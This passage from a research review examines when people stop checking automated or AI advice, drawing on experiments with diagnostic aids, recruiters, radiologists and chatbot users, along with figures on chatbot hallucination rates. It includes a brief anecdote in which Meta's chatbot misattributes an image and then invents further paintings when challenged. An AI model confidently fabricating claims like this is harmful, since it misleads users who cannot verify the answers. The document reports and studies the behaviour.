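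Even a much worse system, one that is wrong 14 percent of the time, would get through 20 checks without an error about one time in 20, which is the usual cutoff in statistics for ruling something out. So 20 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 14 percent. Ruling out an error rate of 1 percent by the same standard takes 299 clean checks.

Few people check that much. The last column of this table is for a user who checks one answer in ten, chosen at random:

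| System's accuracy | Chance that 20 checks find no error | Answers received per error found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | 100 |
| 95% | 36% | 200 |
| 99% | 82% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 10,000 |

If this user gets 20 answers every working day, their checks will turn up an error about once every two weeks at 95 percent accuracy, once every ten weeks at 99 percent, and once every two years at 99.9 percent.

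Luck can also lead people to different views of the same system. If 100 people each check 20 answers from a system that is 95 percent accurate, about 36 will find no errors, 38 will find one, and 26 will find two or more. People who take these results at face value will think the system is perfect, 95 percent accurate, or at most 90 percent accurate. Some will stop checking and others will keep checking, even though they face the same stakes.

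Users can also overestimate a system's accuracy by counting unchecked answers as correct. Someone who checks one answer in ten from a 90 percent accurate system finds one error per 100 answers, and may conclude that the system is 99 percent accurate. For the invoice clerk, whose break-even accuracy was 95 percent, this mistake would make checking look like a waste of time. If the clerk then cut down to one check in 50, the software would appear 99.8 percent accurate.

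Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe a similar feedback loop in *Misuse of automation*. Good advice raises trust, so people check less, and if nothing seems to go wrong, they check even less. The researchers expected a failure that people notice to have the opposite effect, and a stronger one than good advice.

### One early failure

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested this in the second of two experiments reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which ran by itself until a fault occurred. An automated aid then gave a diagnosis. Before approving a repair, participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to confirm. The researchers measured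 checking as the share of these necessary readings that a person completed. They had warned everyone that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it.

The 88 participants in this experiment worked in four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid's very first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. This table shows how many people followed that final wrong diagnosis:

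| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In total, nine of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because only 11 people made the error. The number of correct diagnoses the aid made beforehand had no significant effect. Among people who had seen no failure, fewer were misled after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, whereas growing complacency would have misled more.

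In the two groups that worked for the full two hours, people who had seen one early failure completed 97.4 percent of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0 percent for people who had not. Those who had seen the failure therefore skipped checks about a third as often. Because the groups were made up of different people, this doesn't show how anyone's checking changed after a failure. Neither group's checking declined significantly during the session.

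After the early failure, people's trust ratings for the aid dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking stayed almost complete even as trust returned, so a researcher who relied on the ratings alone would have concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off.

People who saw the aid fail may have become more careful because its overall record was worse, rather than because the error shook them. By the end of the long session, one group had seen the aid get 20 diagnoses out of 20 right, and the other had seen 20 out of 21. The second record is about 95 percent accurate, which would justify some extra checking. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give everyone one error, early for some people and late for others, and then compare their checking.

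### Checks that teach nothing

Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and questioned them, four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, though the meter had shown it was much too low. Only one person knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

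Manzey and colleagues had seen signs of this in their first experiment, in which 42 students received 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had completed all the necessary checks. Of 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Students who caught the aid's mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right.

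A click record would count these inattentive checks, even though the person making them learned nothing. The earlier arithmetic assumed that every check catches any error in the answer. If checks catch only half of the errors, someone who checks one answer in ten from a 95 percent accurate system will notice an error once every 400 answers instead of once every 200.

### Learning about one kind of error

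If people learn from a system's failures, trainers could deliberately show them some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with 24 participants and the same spacecraft simulation. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others heard only that it could fail. Those who had seen the errors later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. Even so, Manzey and colleagues report that 21 percent of the participants, or about five people, later followed a wrong diagnosis.

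In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked whether what people learn from one kind of failure carries over to another. All their trainees heard that the diagnostic aid could fail, but for about half of them it also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one. Only 18 percent of those who had experienced missed faults in training overlooked that fault, compared with 80 percent of those who had only heard about failures. While the aid was silent, the group that had experienced missed faults had looked up information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

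The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and the groups did about equally well. Only 22 percent of the people without the training experience overlooked it. They had apparently learned from a single missed fault during the test what the others had learned in training, though only about ten people remained in each group.

Neither group had learned to doubt the diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong one, 74 percent of the 23 participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. On the first nine faults, those who later followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 49 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 percent for those who caught it. So how the experience of an error affects checking depends on the kind of error. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a quotation may start to check its quotations but still never check its arithmetic.

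Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to a perfect diagnostic aid, then made it give wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. People who got no advice took longer to diagnose the problem and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When advice is missing, users can see that something has failed. Wrong advice may look just like the correct advice that came before it, so users may overlook the errors they most need to learn from.

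The timing of errors could matter too, but it had received almost no attention before Sanchez (2006) studied it with a simulated agricultural vehicle in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*. In an experiment with this simulation, the aid was right 95.4 percent of the time over 240 events, and so made only 11 errors. People whose aid gave mostly false alarms came to rely too little on its alarms and too much on its silence. People whose aid mostly missed obstacles did the reverse. Both patterns may be partly sensible, because an aid that seldom misses anything deserves more trust when it is silent. They also show that people can learn from a few errors which of the aid's outputs to doubt. Older adults adjusted in the same way as younger ones but took longer.

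These results seem to conflict with the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. But people who practice with an aid that is always right see no errors to learn from, and a warning tells them about errors without letting them experience any. Training with real failures seems to work better, though it reduces mistakes without eliminating them.

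### When accuracy changes

A system's accuracy may change, such as after an update or when someone uses it for a new kind of work. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, studied how quickly people notice. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed these data together with data from an earlier experiment by the same team, for a total of 240 students.

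Each student sorted ships into six types. For each ship, they gave their own answer, saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the correct answer. They then estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. The aid's accuracy changed without warning. In one experiment, it switched between 95 and 55 percent every 40 ships for some students and stayed at 75 percent for others. In another, it started at 90 percent, dropped to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 ships, and then returned to 90 percent for the last 80.

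The students' estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy but never fully caught up with it, even with feedback after every ship. The slider they used to answer returned to 50 percent each time, which may have pulled their estimates towards the middle and caused part of this gap. The aid's latest result strongly affected their next estimate.

Hutchinson and colleagues found that a spell of low accuracy continued to depress estimates after the aid had recovered. It is tempting to infer that people punish errors more than they reward successes, but a simple learning rule can produce a similar pattern without any such bias. Under this rule, people move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what just happened:

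new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Someone who thinks the aid is 90 percent accurate lowers that estimate by 0.9α after an error and raises it by 0.1α after a success, so one error has nine times the effect of one success. At an estimate of 50 percent, the two effects are equal. Trust in a very accurate system should therefore fall quickly and return slowly, simply because its errors are more surprising than its successes.

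Strickland and colleagues found that a slightly more complicated rule fitted better in seven of their eight conditions. It assumes that people keep a slow estimate and a fast one, and report the slow one unless the two are far apart, in which case they report the fast one. Suppose the slow estimate has a learning rate of 3 percent, the fast one has a rate of 35 percent, and people switch when the gap exceeds 30 points, values close to several of the averages in the study. If both estimates start at 80 percent and the aid makes an error, the slow one falls to about 78 percent and the fast one to 52. The gap is 26 points, so the person reports 78 percent. If the next answer is also wrong, the slow estimate falls to 75 percent and the fast one to 34. The gap is now more than 30 points, so the person reports 34 percent.

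If five correct answers separate the two errors, the gap never reaches 30 points, and the person still reports about 78 percent after the second error. Under this rule, two users who see the same number of errors in the same number of answers could briefly hold very different opinions because one of them saw the errors back to back.

The rule doesn't describe everyone. Strickland and colleagues could identify a clearly best model for 83 percent of the students. Among them, a model in which the estimate never changed was best for 47 percent of those whose aid dropped from 90 to 70 percent accuracy, but for only 4 percent of those whose aid dropped to 30 percent. Some of the students whose estimate never changed may not have been trying to learn. But many people may also fail to notice a moderate decline in accuracy, even when they are told the right answer every time.

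Hutchinson and colleagues found that students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they rated its accuracy above their own. After a period of low accuracy, though, acceptance followed perceived accuracy less closely. The students had no separate evidence to look up, so these experiments can't show how quickly checking rises or falls.

People still need experience with a system even when they are told its accuracy. In the experiment that began at 90 percent, the researchers told students about the aid's record at the start, but the students' average starting estimates, according to the model, were between 77 and 84 percent. Schuler found that people who were told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to work it out.

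### A threshold that depends on history

If people learn this slowly, the accuracy at which they stop checking will depend on when a researcher measures it. In Schuler's drone task, that accuracy fell from somewhere above 67 percent in the first quarter of the session to between 46 and 57 percent in the last. The machine had not changed, but the students had learned more about it and about how much they lost by checking.

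Users' earlier experience would matter too. People who used an aid when it was 30 percent accurate may think less of it at 90 percent than people who have only known it at 90 percent. A researcher who tested both groups at 90 percent could find that the first group still checks the aid and the second doesn't.

Without feedback, the accuracy at which people stop checking may also be higher than the accuracy at which they start again. Suppose a tool is 99 percent accurate, and a user has come to check only one in 50 of its answers. An update then lowers its accuracy to 90 percent. Someone who still checked every answer would expect to find an error within about ten answers. This user will find one about every 500 answers and miss about 49 others in the meantime. An experiment that reveals the right answer after every trial would not show this difference, because both users would learn of the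 decline equally soon.

An experiment measuring how experienced users behave would take a very long time if they had to find the errors for themselves. People who check one in ten answers from a 99 percent accurate system would each have to work through about 10,000 answers to find ten errors.

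## Stakes, expertise and kind of task: studies of AI advice from 2019

If people follow the break-even rule, they should keep checking more accurate machines when the stakes are higher. A direct test would give people something to check and count how often they check it at several levels of accuracy, for each of at least two levels of stakes. Each of the main experiments since 2019 includes only part of this test.

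A finding that stakes have no effect counts against the rule only if the experimenter chose stakes and an accuracy at which the rule predicts a difference. At 90 percent accuracy, the 2-dollar check is worth making for the 100-dollar error but not for the 10-dollar one, so people who follow the rule should behave differently in the two cases. At 70 percent accuracy the check is worth making for both errors, and at 99 percent for neither, so an experiment at either level would find no effect of stakes even if everyone followed the rule perfectly.

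### Small sums of money

The largest test of stakes found no significant effect. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 online workers read about 40 speed dates and predict whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, the worker saw a computer model's prediction and could switch to it. Everyone earned $1.50, and some also earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4. The bonus made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer.

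However, these workers could not look anything up. They could only choose between their own judgement and the model's, and the better choice was whichever was more likely to be right, whether a correct answer paid 10 cents or 10,000 dollars. A bonus could have made them think harder, but at 10 cents per correct answer, being right five percentage points more often would have earned them only half a cent more per date. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the break-even rule, and Yin and colleagues warn that much higher stakes, as in medicine, might have an effect.

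The model's stated accuracy did matter. The researchers told some workers that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on other data, and told the rest nothing. All of them saw the same predictions, 80 percent of which were correct. Workers who heard 90 or 95 percent switched to the model's answer more often than those who heard 60 or 70 percent or no figure, with few significant differences within either group. Agreement seems to jump somewhere between 70 and 90 percent, but the researchers tested no figure in between, and workers who agreed with the model may still have checked its answers.

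Halfway through, the workers learned their own score and the model's. The model's stated accuracy had explained about 6 percent of the variation in switching before this feedback, but explained only 1.4 percent afterwards. In a further experiment with 1,042 people, the model got 55, 80 or 100 percent of the first 20 dates right, then made identical predictions for everyone on the last 20. People switched to its answers more often in the second half when its early record was better.

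Higher stakes didn't help people tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people decide whether each of 24 reviews was genuine, see an AI system's opinion, and decide again. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. People earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and for some reviews they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one, which raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30.

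Haduong and Smith expected the penalty to make people use the advice better, but it didn't. Two of the three groups became slightly less likely to stick with a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it, although the type of pressure did not significantly predict how people used advice. Here too people had nothing to look up, and people working alone can barely tell such reviews apart, getting about 55 percent right. A 30-second limit did more harm than the penalty. People took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30 and became less accurate.

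A larger bonus did lead people to accept fewer wrong answers from an AI in a task where checking was possible. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had people solve mazes with help from an AI, whose answers they could check by tracing the path. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

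Financial incentives had no clear benefit in two tasks where people couldn't check the AI's advice, and reduced overreliance in one where they could. The break-even rule predicts this, but the tasks and payments also differed in other ways. None of the three experiments counted how often people checked.

### A simulated fall

Researchers can't put participants in real danger, so they have often tried to raise the stakes with stories or the threat of inconvenience, with mixed results. In 2010, Perkins and colleagues found that people relied less on a route-planning aid when the story described more hazards on the road. In 2020, Sato and colleagues told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly, and found no overall effect on performance or on where people directed their attention.

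Researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin used virtual reality to simulate physical danger, and counted how often people checked the machine. Their 65 participants played technicians who had to walk out on a ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Before each walk, they had to identify which of several atmospheric conditions was present and apply the right protective coating to the ramp. If they chose wrongly, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't get back in time fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white.

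An automated aid named the condition and the coating for 34 of the participants, who could confirm its diagnosis by opening two to four instrument readings. The aid was always right, but the researchers told them only that it was very reliable and that they should always verify it.

These participants opened fewer of the necessary readings at half a metre than at 70 metres. They also checked less as the session went on, and this decline was much steeper at half a metre. Height had a moderate effect, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in checking that other factors left unexplained.

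But their trust ratings were about the same at both heights, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of research on AI advice, similarly notes that when people report less trust in a system, they don't consistently rely on it less.

As predicted, people in the experiment checked an equally accurate aid more when the stakes were higher. The experiment can't show how much the stakes change the accuracy at which people stop checking, because the aid was always 100 percent accurate. The researchers also excluded three people from the analysis because they never checked anything.

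Participants knew they couldn't really be hurt, and they rated the ramp as less risky by the end of the session. Real workers may get used to danger in a similar way. If they do, they will come to check as if little were at stake, even though an accident would still be just as bad.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Few experiments have given professionals AI systems of different accuracy and measured how much they still examined the material themselves. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a set level. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the correct answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about 40 dollars on average, plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

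One group of recruiters had no AI. The other groups had systems that were right about 75, about 85 or 100 percent of the time, and they knew how accurate their system was. Recruiters had to click buttons to see most of each application, so the study could record what they looked at. They received feedback on 12 practice applications, then judged the remaining 32 without learning whether they were right.

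Dell'Acqua had predicted the outcome with a simple model. A recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision and can guarantee one by investigating, which takes effort valued at C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter should investigate when the AI's rating implies a 10 to 90 percent chance that the applicant is good enough, and otherwise follow the AI.

A more accurate AI puts fewer applicants in that middle range, so the recruiter investigates fewer of them. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they investigate everyone, or with a perfect AI, even though they investigate no one. Some errors get through at every accuracy in between, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

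The recruiters behaved partly as predicted. Those with the 75 percent AI spent more time and effort on applications than those with the 85 percent AI, and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Dell’Acqua also reports that they made better decisions, but the difference was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critical reading of the results, calculates these accuracies from the published tables:

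| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74.4% |

Collins points out that the better AI's advantage disappeared because recruiters overruled it. They would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had copied it, so they must have rejected at least ten correct recommendations per 100 applications. In the model, effort always leads to the right answer, but these recruiters were right only about 72 percent of the time on their own. Reading an application was therefore a poor check on the AI, so they had good reason to look less and would have been right more often if they had deferred more.

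It is also unclear what made them look less. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that people responded to these words rather than the percentages. But in the speed-dating experiment, where only the number changed, people switched more often when they heard 90 percent than 70. It is not known whether a change from 75 to 85 percent alone would make people look less.

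### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Doctors make high-stakes decisions at work, but most experiments on AI advice give them simulated cases, in which no patient can be harmed. These experiments show more about how doctors handle wrong advice than about how they respond to high stakes.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for signs of breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

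| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. All of them could see the image, but the figures don't show whether they looked at it too briefly or saw the signs and deferred anyway. Because the comparison doesn't include ratings made without a suggestion, it also can't separate the benefit of right suggestions from the harm of wrong ones.

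Another simulated diagnostic study, with 223 healthcare professionals, did compare advice with a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than that baseline, while correct advice raised the probability of a right decision tenfold. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, in which case someone who was right half the time at baseline would be right about 91 percent of the time with correct advice. The review also reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that users defer more when an output is harder to verify.

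Trials with language models have found both too much and too little reliance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnoses leaned towards a model's suggestions even when they were wrong. But in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those using only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports. Most physicians evidently gained little from a tool that was better than them at these cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks that found a modest improvement.

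A trial in working clinics found no sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance. This is reassuring, but a physician who accepted a good assessment without checking it might write much the same notes as one who reached the same conclusion alone. The analysis did not test what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

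These medical studies compare right advice with wrong advice, or AI with no AI. None compares systems of different accuracy, so they can't show whether doctors check less as accuracy rises.

Experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the less accurate AI, but worse with the more accurate one. Both results make sense if experienced people give more weight to their own judgement, which helps when the machine is wrong and they know better, but hurts when the machine is more accurate than they are.

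### Hard questions

An answer can be hard to check because checking takes longer or because it still leaves the person unsure. Tracing a path through a large maze takes more effort than through a small one, but it shows whether the path leads to the exit. A short biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader may still not know which one it describes.

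Both kinds of difficulty lower the break-even accuracy, because checks either take more effort or catch fewer errors. People should therefore stop checking hard answers at a lower accuracy than easy ones. But AI systems may be wrong more often on hard questions, which is a reason to check those answers more.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) review earlier experiments in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* and conclude that people tend to rely on AI more when decisions are harder. In their own experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose each subject's profession from five options, with the help of an AI that was right 73.7 percent of the time. For about half the participants, the AI highlighted the words that had most influenced its choice. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about the profession without the AI.

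The highlights led people to accept fewer wrong answers on easy biographies, but not on hard ones, where they may have had the opposite effect. In the maze experiments, by contrast, explanations reduced overreliance on the harder task. This fits the way the tasks were hard, since an explanation can save someone the work of tracing a path, but highlighted words don't help a reader who can't tell what they imply.

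People also rely on AI more when they think it is better at the task than they are. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that after feedback, people tended to trust the model more if it had scored higher than they had, and less if it had scored lower. The exception was a model that had done much worse than its stated accuracy. Comparing scores is a sensible way to decide whether to follow the model when people can't look up the answer, but in ordinary use they seldom see either score.

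Without such feedback, people have to rely on their expectations of AI. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave people transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which one was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could switch to it. The AI was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, and participants did only slightly better than that on their own.

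People with an AI adviser that was 20 percent accurate scored worse than their own first guesses would have, unless the researchers told them how accurate it was. Revealing the accuracy of the 60 percent adviser changed little, because people already expected an AI to be about that good. Each adviser came with a different set of transcripts, so comparing advisers is less reliable than comparing people who knew an adviser's accuracy with people who didn't.

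A pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), asked 23 people from several countries at a university campus in Germany whether they could verify AI answers. Of the 22 who responded to this question, 19 felt able to verify answers to simple problems (86 percent), 15 to difficult ones (68 percent) and 13 to complex ones (59 percent).

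They were also more willing to use AI on problems whose answers were harder to check. Only one of the 23 would have asked ChatGPT to work out 20 percent of 150, but 16 would have asked it about a two-step probability problem. If this pattern holds more widely, people use AI least on the tasks where they could most easily catch its errors.

The percentages are rough because the study included so few people, and those who felt able to check an answer may not have checked it. The paper's most striking figure also looks wrong. It reports that belief in the answer to an optimization problem exceeded actual correctness by 80.8 percentage points, based on 13.0 percent of people solving it. Elsewhere it reports that 11 of 23 people solved the problem, or 47.8 percent, which would make the gap 46 points. Both figures compare the beliefs of people who used ChatGPT with the results of everyone who tried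 the problem.

### Information or a recommendation

A system can also make people look at the data themselves by leaving part of the work to them. In the virtual-reality experiment, 31 participants had an aid that only narrowed down the possible atmospheric conditions, so they had to open some readings to finish the diagnosis. They opened a similar share of the readings at both heights. They also opened more than the participants whose aid named the condition, though the gap was smaller at 70 metres.

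The comparison is not quite fair, because people whose aid only narrowed the options needed the readings to reach a diagnosis, while those given a full diagnosis needed them only to check it. The extra looking also brought no benefit in this experiment. People given a full diagnosis were faster and made more correct diagnoses, as one would expect when the aid is never wrong. An aid that only narrows the options would have to prevent enough errors to justify the extra time.

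Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a similar trade-off in a game where an AI either recommended a move or only signalled that the player should pay attention. Both kinds of help were better than none. Recommendations improved the immediate move more, but players put in less effort and were less prepared for the moves that followed. Attention signals made players think harder and improved their later moves too.

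The action a system recommends may matter as well. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder and colleagues varied an AI's accuracy in a betting task whose payoffs encouraged risk-taking. When the AI was more accurate, people relied more on its advice to pass on a bet but were no more likely to follow its advice to place one, a difference that a single rate of agreement would have hidden.

None of these studies located an accuracy at which people stopped checking:

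| Factor | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Threshold or rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small payments, nothing to look up | No clear effect on use of advice | Good for these sums: two experiments, one with 1,994 people | Rate of agreement or switching |
| Larger bonus, answer can be checked | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Moderate: one set of maze experiments | Rate of overreliance |
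| Simulated physical danger | More checking | Limited: one experiment with 65 people | Rate of checking at one accuracy |
| Higher stated accuracy | More switching to the model's answer | Good: 1,994 people | Rate of switching, with a jump between 70% and 90% |
| AI right 85% of the time instead of 75% | Less time and effort | Limited: one field experiment, in which the wording also varied | Rate of looking |
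| More experience | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, but worse use of very accurate AI | Moderate: two studies of professionals | Rate of correct decisions |
| Harder decisions | More reliance, and fewer people feel able to check | Moderate for reliance, weak for ability to check | Rate of reliance and self-reports |
| Recommendation instead of partial information | Less looking and less effort | Limited: two experiments, neither of which varied accuracy | Rate of looking and quality of later moves |

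## Checking chatbot answers, 2023 to 2026

An alarm gives one of two signals, and participants in the chemical plant experiments needed about eight seconds to check whether it was right. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen statements. The false ones usually read like the true ones, and nobody tells the user afterwards which were false. Checking the answer can take ten minutes, even if the question took ten seconds to type.

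A chatbot's measured accuracy depends on whether one counts correct claims or error-free answers, and it isn't obvious which to count. If each answer makes ten claims, and each claim independently has a 98 percent chance of being right, only about 82 percent of answers will be free of errors (0.98<sup>10</sup>).

Suppose, as with the invoice clerk, that a check takes one minute and an uncaught error takes 20 minutes to fix. Checking all ten claims would take ten minutes and save an average of four minutes. A user who can't tell which claims are doubtful should therefore check none of them, even though nearly one answer in five contains an error.

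Some users ask the chatbot itself whether it is sure, which can fail badly. In Exit78's *The Quiet Problem With AI*, a blogger describes making an image with an AI tool and asking Meta's chatbot to help identify the picture it was based on. The chatbot attributed the image to the realist painter Carrie Ballantine. When the blogger objected, the chatbot named at least five other Ballantine paintings before withdrawing the claim. Someone who had found the image online would not have known, as the blogger did, that these answers were wrong.

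### Accuracy that depends on the question

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68 percent. It would be much more accurate on the everyday questions people ordinarily ask.

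The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50 percent gives five wrong answers, not 50. The rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model can know more than another and still give less trustworthy answers. The test's net score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which lets us estimate how two models did on every 100 questions:

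| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partial answer or none | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

(The second column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon. But leaving out partial answers, about 76 percent of Claude's answers were right, compared with 93 percent of Gemini's. A user therefore has more reason to check an answer to one of these questions if it came from Claude, even though Claude had the higher overall accuracy. An alarm's overall accuracy and its predictive value can differ in the same way.

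These figures also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A user who had slowly learned how far to trust the first model would have had to learn this again for the second.

### Wrong answers beside a search button

The best record of how people check chatbot answers comes from the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, who used a browser extension to log the pages that 199 people visited. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and, below it, a button that opened a Google search. People could also use any other source, including other chatbots. Three of the six chatbot answers were wrong.

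On each question, 62 to 64 percent of people opened at least one other page. About 55 percent opened an ordinary website, and roughly 20 percent consulted another AI source. The chatbot's answers contained working links, but people who checked almost always ran their own search, and the links made up only 1 percent of the ordinary pages opened.

Participants had little financial reason to check. They earned £12.50 an hour, plus 10 pence for each correct answer. At 50 percent accuracy, even a perfect check would have raised the expected bonus by only 5 pence, or about 14 seconds' pay. People may have checked because they wanted to be right, because they saw the button for it, or because they knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey dropped out after reading about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

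Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. If everyone had had the same 55 percent chance of checking each answer, about six people would have checked all six and about two would have checked none. But when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, and 33 said they always checked.

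People checked right and wrong answers equally often. Yazan and colleagues conclude that reliance doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy, but their experiment can't show this. Before checking, participants couldn't know which answers were wrong, and the researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to look alike. Everyone also used a chatbot with the same overall accuracy.

People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open other websites and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had looked up the answers and found errors.

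The checks often failed. We calculate from the researchers' statistical model that a typical participant answered about 70 percent of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 23 percent when it was wrong. People who opened more websites were no more accurate. This was largely because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results. For example, the chatbot might say that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognize themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins were first, in 2001, but many websites credit the better-known elephant study of 2006, so a quick search could confirm the error.

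People who used other AI sources more were more accurate overall, but individuals did no better on the questions where they used those sources more than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore be due to the kind of person who consults a second chatbot rather than to the second chatbot itself.

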